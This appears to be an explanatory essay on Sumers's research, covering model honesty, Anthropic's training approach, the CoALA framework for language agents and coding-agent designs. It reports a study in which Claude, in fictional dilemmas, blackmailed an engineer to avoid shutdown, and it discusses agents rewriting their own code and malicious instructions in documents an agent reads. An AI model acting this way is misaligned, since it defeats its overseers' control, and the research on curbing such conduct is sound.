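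Later work suggests that the effect of reasoning depends on the kind of conflict. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) reports that reasoning makes models more honest, and more so the longer they reason, in dilemmas where being honest means giving up more and more. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked models what someone would say about a friend's bad cake, where truth conflicts with kindness. Versions of Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models that reasoned first gave more weight to being informative and less to sparing the friend's feelings. Prompts to be kind or informative also affected the models more than they affect people. Neither study repeats the 2024 test, in which a falsehood helps the listener choose well, so they don't overturn its result for the older models, but they do make that result a poor guide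 to how current models behave.

Researchers also still treat honesty as one value among several. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), models that put a higher value on honesty in their stated preferences lied less often, although the correlation was moderate.

Exaggeration does no harm if the listener knows how much to subtract. In *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), eight models advised a receiver whose interests differed from theirs by a known amount. By default, they reported the true state plus that amount, so a receiver who had learned the pattern could recover the true state exactly. The 2022 pragmatic listener made the same kind of correction, but for people who hadn't exaggerated. The 2026 experiment provides little evidence about how the models respond to temptation, because vaguer messages would usually have left them worse off.

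### Reasons and rules at Anthropic

Anthropic, where Sumers went after Princeton, faces a version of the guide's problem when it trains Claude. This parallel is an interpretation, since none of the three Anthropic texts discussed here tests the horizon result. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly explains Anthropic's reasoning instead of listing rules, partly because rules might fail to anticipate some situations. A text that guides Claude through countless conversations has a very long horizon, so descriptions would work better under the 2022 model. The constitution also keeps some hard constraints, which are things Claude should never do. The horizon formula doesn't justify these, because it averages over rewards and gives no special weight to rare disasters.

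Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, provide the closest thing to evidence. They wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas lowered misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised users on their own dilemmas, worked at least as well, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment.

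The broader improvement fits the parallel, since reasons carried over to unfamiliar situations. The weak effect of the plain examples fits it less well, because they closely resembled the test, and an instruction in the mushroom game works best in the situation the speaker had in mind. The quality of the writing may also explain part of the difference. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to match the constitution, misbehaviour went back up to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues think that combining principles with demonstrations works best, but a guide who can make only one remark can't do both.

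Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more cautious, writing that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The mushroom game assumes reliable generalization, because the researchers programmed the literal listener to apply "green is +2" to every green mushroom it encounters. A language model that has learned a principle in one setting may not apply it in the next, and the advantage of descriptions at long horizons depends on it doing so.

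## CoALA and later work on language agents, 2023–2026

The learner in the shape game stored all its information about its teacher's preferences in nine reward weights and made only one kind of decision. An agent that shops or writes software for someone has far more to remember and many more possible actions. By 2023, researchers were building language agents, which use a large language model to choose actions in an environment, but each group described them in its own terms. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common framework, CoALA, which describes an agent by its memories, the actions it can take and the procedure by which it chooses among them. Sumers and Shunyu Yao contributed equally and decided the order of their names by coin toss.

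### Rules that rewrite strings

The framework borrows from production systems, an older idea in logic and AI. A production is a rule that specifies an action the system may take whenever a precondition holds. In the version the logician Emil Post described in 1943, the rules rewrite strings of symbols. For example, the rule XYZ → XWZ lets the system replace Y with W wherever Y stands between X and Z.

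Such rules only determine which strings are possible. To get an algorithm, someone has to decide which rule goes first. One of the paper's examples divides a number by five. In a slightly adapted version, the number is a row of strokes and there are three rules, in order of priority:

1. Replace a colon and the five strokes after it with one stroke and a colon.
2. If there is a colon, stop.
3. Put a colon at the start.

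Only the third rule applies to eleven strokes, and it produces :IIIIIIIIIII. The first rule then applies twice, producing I:IIIIII and II:I. Too few strokes now remain for the first rule, so the second one ends the process, and the answer is 2 remainder 1. If the first two rules swapped places, the process would stop before dividing anything.

In 1972, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon modeled human problem solving with productions whose preconditions describe the world rather than strings. One of their rules for a thermostat turns on the furnace if it is off and the room is below 70 degrees. Another calls for repairs and turns on an electric heater if the room is below 32. In a freezing room with the furnace off, both rules match, so the agent again needs a way to choose between them.

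Cognitive architectures combine a procedure for choosing actions with several kinds of memory. In Soar, which John Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom described in 1987, working memory holds the agent's current perceptions, goals and intermediate results. Long-term memory holds facts, past experiences and the rules themselves. In each cycle, the rules that match working memory propose and rank possible actions, Soar picks the best, and more rules carry it out. If no action is valid or several tie, Soar creates a subgoal to resolve the impasse. It can then save the solution as a new rule so that it doesn't have to repeat the search.

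According to Sumers and colleagues, architectures like Soar became less popular in AI because they work only in domains that people can describe in formal logic and require many hand-written rules. A language model can work with any text, and it learns from its training data instead of from hand-written rules.

### Language models as production systems

If X is a prompt and Y a continuation, a language model that completes the prompt is applying the production X → X Y. The model gives each possible Y a probability, P(Y | X), and samples one. Prompting techniques then become sequences of productions. In self-critique, for instance, a model answers a question, criticizes its answer and tries again. With Q for the question, A for an answer and C for the critique, this is

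Q → Q A → Q A C → Q A C A.

Suppose the question is how many days it is from 30 January to 2 March in a leap year. The model answers 31, notes in its critique that February has 29 days in a leap year, and then answers 32. The same model writes all three steps, but a programmer decided that a critique should follow the first answer. This fixed order determines which step comes next, as priority did in the division example. Since such a simple control can help a language model, Sumers and colleagues suggest that the more elaborate controls in architectures like Soar might help too.

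The analogy is weakest on the main strength of production systems, which is that people can read their rules. Nobody can read a language model's rules. If the model reads a correct critique and still answers 31, nobody can find the rule responsible, whereas they could in the division algorithm, and a second attempt might produce 32 anyway. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that this makes language models hard to analyse and control. The notation also doesn't show whether a critique is good, since it looks the same when a critique leads the model to abandon a correct answer. So the analogy gives a reason to try Soar's controls on a language model, but no assurance that they will work as reliably there.

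### Memories, actions and a shop assistant

CoALA keeps Soar's four kinds of memory. Working memory holds what the agent needs for its current decision. The language model retains nothing between calls, so the agent's program keeps working memory outside the model, builds each prompt from it, and writes the results back to it. Episodic memory stores the agent's experiences, and semantic memory stores facts about the world and the agent. Procedural memory consists of the agent's code and the model's weights.

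The agent has four kinds of action. Retrieval copies information from long-term memory into working memory. Reasoning uses the language model to produce new content from what is in working memory. Learning writes to long-term memory by saving a sentence, retraining the model or changing the code. Grounding means acting on the outside world, for example by moving a robot, talking to a person or using a website. In Sumers's 2021 and 2022 papers, the term meant linking words to things in the task.

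A decision cycle begins with planning, in which the agent uses reasoning and retrieval to propose and evaluate one or more actions. It then selects one, or rejects them all and proposes others. The agent executes the selected action, which is either grounding or learning, and the cycle starts again. An agent can therefore decide when to learn, although most agents in 2023 learned on a fixed schedule.

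Sumers and colleagues illustrate the design process with a shopping assistant for an online retailer.

| Memory | What it holds | Assistant's access |
|---|---|---|
| Working | The current conversation | Read and write |
| Episodic | Each customer's past purchases and conversations | Read and write |
| Semantic | The items for sale | Read only |
| Procedural | The functions that search the other memories | Read only |

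The assistant can write to episodic memory because it needs to remember its dealings with customers. It can't write to the other long-term memories because it shouldn't change the inventory or its own code. Suppose a customer who has bought only running gear asks for "something waterproof". The assistant retrieves the earlier purchases, infers that the customer may want running shoes or a light jacket, and searches for those. It then considers whether the results would satisfy this customer, and either shows them or searches again. When the conversation ends, it saves a summary of it in episodic memory.

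Under these restrictions, if several customers mention that a jacket leaks, the assistant can't add this to the product's entry. It can use this information only if it happens to retrieve one of those conversations.

### Three agents in the same terms

CoALA's vocabulary makes it easier to compare agents that look very different. Yao led the work on two of the three agents below, so he was partly classifying his own designs.

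| | ReAct | Voyager | Tree of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on | Wikipedia, text games, websites | The game Minecraft | Nothing, except to submit an answer |
| Long-term memory it can write to | None | Procedural | None |
| Internal actions | Reasoning | Reasoning, retrieval, learning | Reasoning |
| Planning | Proposes one action | Proposes one action | Proposes, evaluates and selects |

A ReAct agent writes out its reasoning about what to do next, acts, reads the result and reasons again. It does not compare alternatives or keep any memory after the task ends.

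Voyager sets itself a task in Minecraft, such as fighting a zombie, and writes a short program to do it. If the program fails, Voyager revises it based on what happened. If it works, Voyager saves it to a skill library, where later programs can use it. For example, the program for fighting zombies can call the one for making a stone sword. In experiments, Voyager explored more of the game than ReAct did, and the skill library contributed to its success.

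Tree of Thoughts solves puzzles such as the game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, an agent might begin with 4 + 9 = 13. That leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24, but an agent that considers only one step at a time may not notice until it has used all the numbers. Tree of Thoughts proposes several first steps and uses the language model to judge how promising each one is. It can then drop 4 + 9 and pursue 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Those make 24 as (10 − 4) × 4.

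Voyager accumulates skills but considers one plan at a time, while Tree of Thoughts weighs alternatives but carries nothing over from one puzzle to the next. Sumers and colleagues thought one of the most exciting directions for future agents was to combine more deliberate decision-making with long-term memory and real tasks.

### Worst cases

Sumers and colleagues consider writing to procedural memory significantly riskier than storing facts or experiences, because an agent that changes its own code can easily introduce bugs or subvert its designers' intentions. In 2023 they knew of no language agent that rewrote its own procedures for learning or making decisions. Grounding actions can do harm outside the agent, for example by deleting files. Sumers and colleagues suggest giving an agent only the actions its task requires, and considering the worst that the whole set could allow. If the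 shopping assistant chose the worst available action at every step, it could mislead customers and save false records about them, but it could not change the shop's prices.

The number of actions an agent can take is a poor guide to its risk. Mini-SWE-Agent, a coding agent of about 100 lines, has only one tool, but that tool is a command line, which can delete files. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) criticizes work on cognitive architectures for rarely addressing security. This is a little unfair to CoALA, which discusses dangerous actions, though only briefly and without providing a mechanism for blocking them. *From Craft to Constitution* (2025) makes a related criticism, calling CoALA a "blueprint" for describing agents and offering its own system, ArbiterOS, as an architecture that can enforce its rules.

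### Who uses the framework

The CoALA paper reports no experiments. Its main evidence is that existing agents fit the framework. This is weak support, because categories as broad as "memory" and "action" would fit almost any agent. Better evidence would be that the categories help people build agents or predict where agents will fail.

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, adopted the memory categories early. Its chief executive, Harrison Chase, had proofread the CoALA paper. In *Memory for agents*, Chase (2024) called the paper his favourite account of how types of human memory correspond to types of agent memory. But he had seen few agents, if any, that rewrote their own code or retrained their own models. Some did edit their standing instructions.

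By 2026, LangChain was selling a product that does this routinely. Chase (2026) explains in *How we built Agent Builder's memory system* that the product stores an agent's memory as files. If a user tells a meeting-summary agent to use bullet points, the agent adds the preference to its instructions and follows it the next week. The learners in Sumers's earlier work turned such remarks into reward weights, whereas this agent stores them as text. In CoALA's terms, it is writing to procedural memory, which Sumers and colleagues thought was the riskiest kind of learning. By default, a person must approve each change, mainly in case a document the agent reads contains malicious instructions.

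Chase's agents were good at adding to their memories but poor at generalizing from them. His email assistant listed individual vendors whose sales messages it should ignore, instead of deciding to ignore all unsolicited sales messages. The tourists in the mushroom game had the same difficulty working out what an instruction about one mushroom implied about the rest. CoALA describes where the assistant can store a rule it has learned, but not how general that rule should be.

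The categories can also be hard to apply. Chase counts files of instructions for particular tasks, which the industry calls skills, as semantic memory. CoALA puts Voyager's skills in procedural memory, and files that tell an agent how to do something seem to belong there too.

*MAPLE*, a 2026 design for agents that adapt to their users, bases its classification of memory partly on CoALA. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) describes CoALA as the standard reference on agent memory, but criticizes it for not giving semantic and episodic memory different rules for updating and forgetting. It argues that a fact should remain until better evidence replaces it, but the memory of a particular conversation can fade unless it leads to a lasting change in behaviour. The shop's assistant should never forget that a jacket is waterproof merely because the entry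 is old, but a customer's search for a birthday present two years ago is probably of little use in predicting what they want now.

In the 2026 position paper *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, including CoALA co-author Griffiths, argue that CoALA left the question of how to build such agents for future work. They propose borrowing more specific designs from psychology and computer science. One existing planner, for example, has modules modelled on what researchers believe the brain's prefrontal cortex does. Separate modules handle tasks such as breaking up a problem, proposing actions, predicting their results and spotting errors. The planner does well on multi-step puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi.

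Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, examined how much of the older cognitive architectures had carried over to language agents. They compared ten of those architectures with eight families of general agent software and 42 more specialized systems. Memory stores, tools and decision loops were widespread, but they found only separate pieces of Soar's response to an impasse. Some systems diagnose errors, others can go back and try another branch, and others learn from failure. None of the systems they reviewed went through Soar's full sequence of recognizing a particular kind of impasse, solving it in a separate workspace and turning the solution into a reusable rule. Their classification is provisional, and they don't claim that adding the full sequence would improve performance.

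### Whether models absorb the modules

A more basic objection is that stronger language models might make separate modules unnecessary. Sumers and colleagues raised this in 2023. They imagined "GPT-N", a future model that could list its possible actions, simulate and evaluate each one, and keep its entire long-term memory in a very long prompt. Its successor might do all this internally and output only the next action. They thought such models unlikely in the near future but expected better models to change how much each component matters. Longer prompts, for instance, could reduce the need for long-term memory. They argued that even if a single model performed the functions of every module, CoALA could help researchers look for the corresponding mechanisms inside it.

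That last reply makes CoALA hard to refute, since it would remain useful whether the modules were in the code or in the model. The expectation that the modules' importance would change is easier to check, and coding agents provide the best evidence.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The researchers divide the software around the model into seven subsystems, including one for memory and context management but none for planning. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) reports that most popular agents share the same basic loop, which is essentially ReAct. The model outputs a tool call, the program runs the tool and adds the result to memory, and the model then chooses the next step. In the small research agent of *Understanding the Architecture of Coding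 Agents* (2026), this loop takes only 18 lines of code.

Some agents still use planning code. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, found that 7 of 13 open-source coding agents, all released by March 2025, used a ReAct loop as their main control. But 11 combined several techniques, such as making a plan before acting or retrying after a failed test, and one ran a full tree search. Rombaut also objects to surveys that classify agents by whether they have "memory" or "planning", because an agent with a tree search and one with a simple loop both qualify. This criticism applies less to CoALA, which distinguishes proposing a single action from evaluating several. CoALA is less useful for comparing the seven strategies Rombaut found for shortening an agent's history when it grows too long.

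Liu and colleagues suggest that many agents now need so little planning code because models that reason before answering can often break up a task and solve the parts on their own. Sumers and colleagues had predicted in 2023 that developers would train models for the kinds of reasoning agents need. The deliberation they hoped for has partly arrived, though more of it happens inside the model than CoALA's diagrams suggest.

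Memory has stayed outside the model to a greater degree. The version of Claude Code tested in *SWE-Milestone* (2026) summarized its history after using about 80% of the 200,000 tokens, or pieces of text, the model could take in at once. Codex did so at about 90% of 272,000, with a model trained to continue from its own summaries. So the model has learned part of the job, but the program still controls when summarizing happens. Codex also keeps memory across sessions, which a longer prompt alone would not provide.

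It is less clear how much elaborate memory helps. Mini-SWE-Agent keeps only a running list of everything that has happened in the current task, yet its reported scores on a standard bug-fixing test are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. The scores come from different models and dates, so they don't isolate the effect of the surrounding software. Barbaste and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an automated process improved a simple coding agent piece by piece. The gains came from long-term memory, tools and the code connecting them, while changing only the standing instructions did not help. For coding agents, at least, CoALA's distinction between kinds of memory has held up better than its emphasis on planning in code.

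### Monitoring computer use at Anthropic

Sumers later led research at Anthropic on detecting misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, which he published with Agarwal and colleagues in February 2025, describes a way to find misuse when the harm is visible only in aggregate. For example, thousands of clicks on a website may be advertising fraud even though a single click may be an innocent test. The system summarizes individual interactions and then summarizes the summaries, so that human reviewers can see the overall pattern. The researchers found it effective at catching both attempted and actual misuse. Apart from deliberate testing, the most harmful behaviour they had seen was a limited amount of advertising spam.
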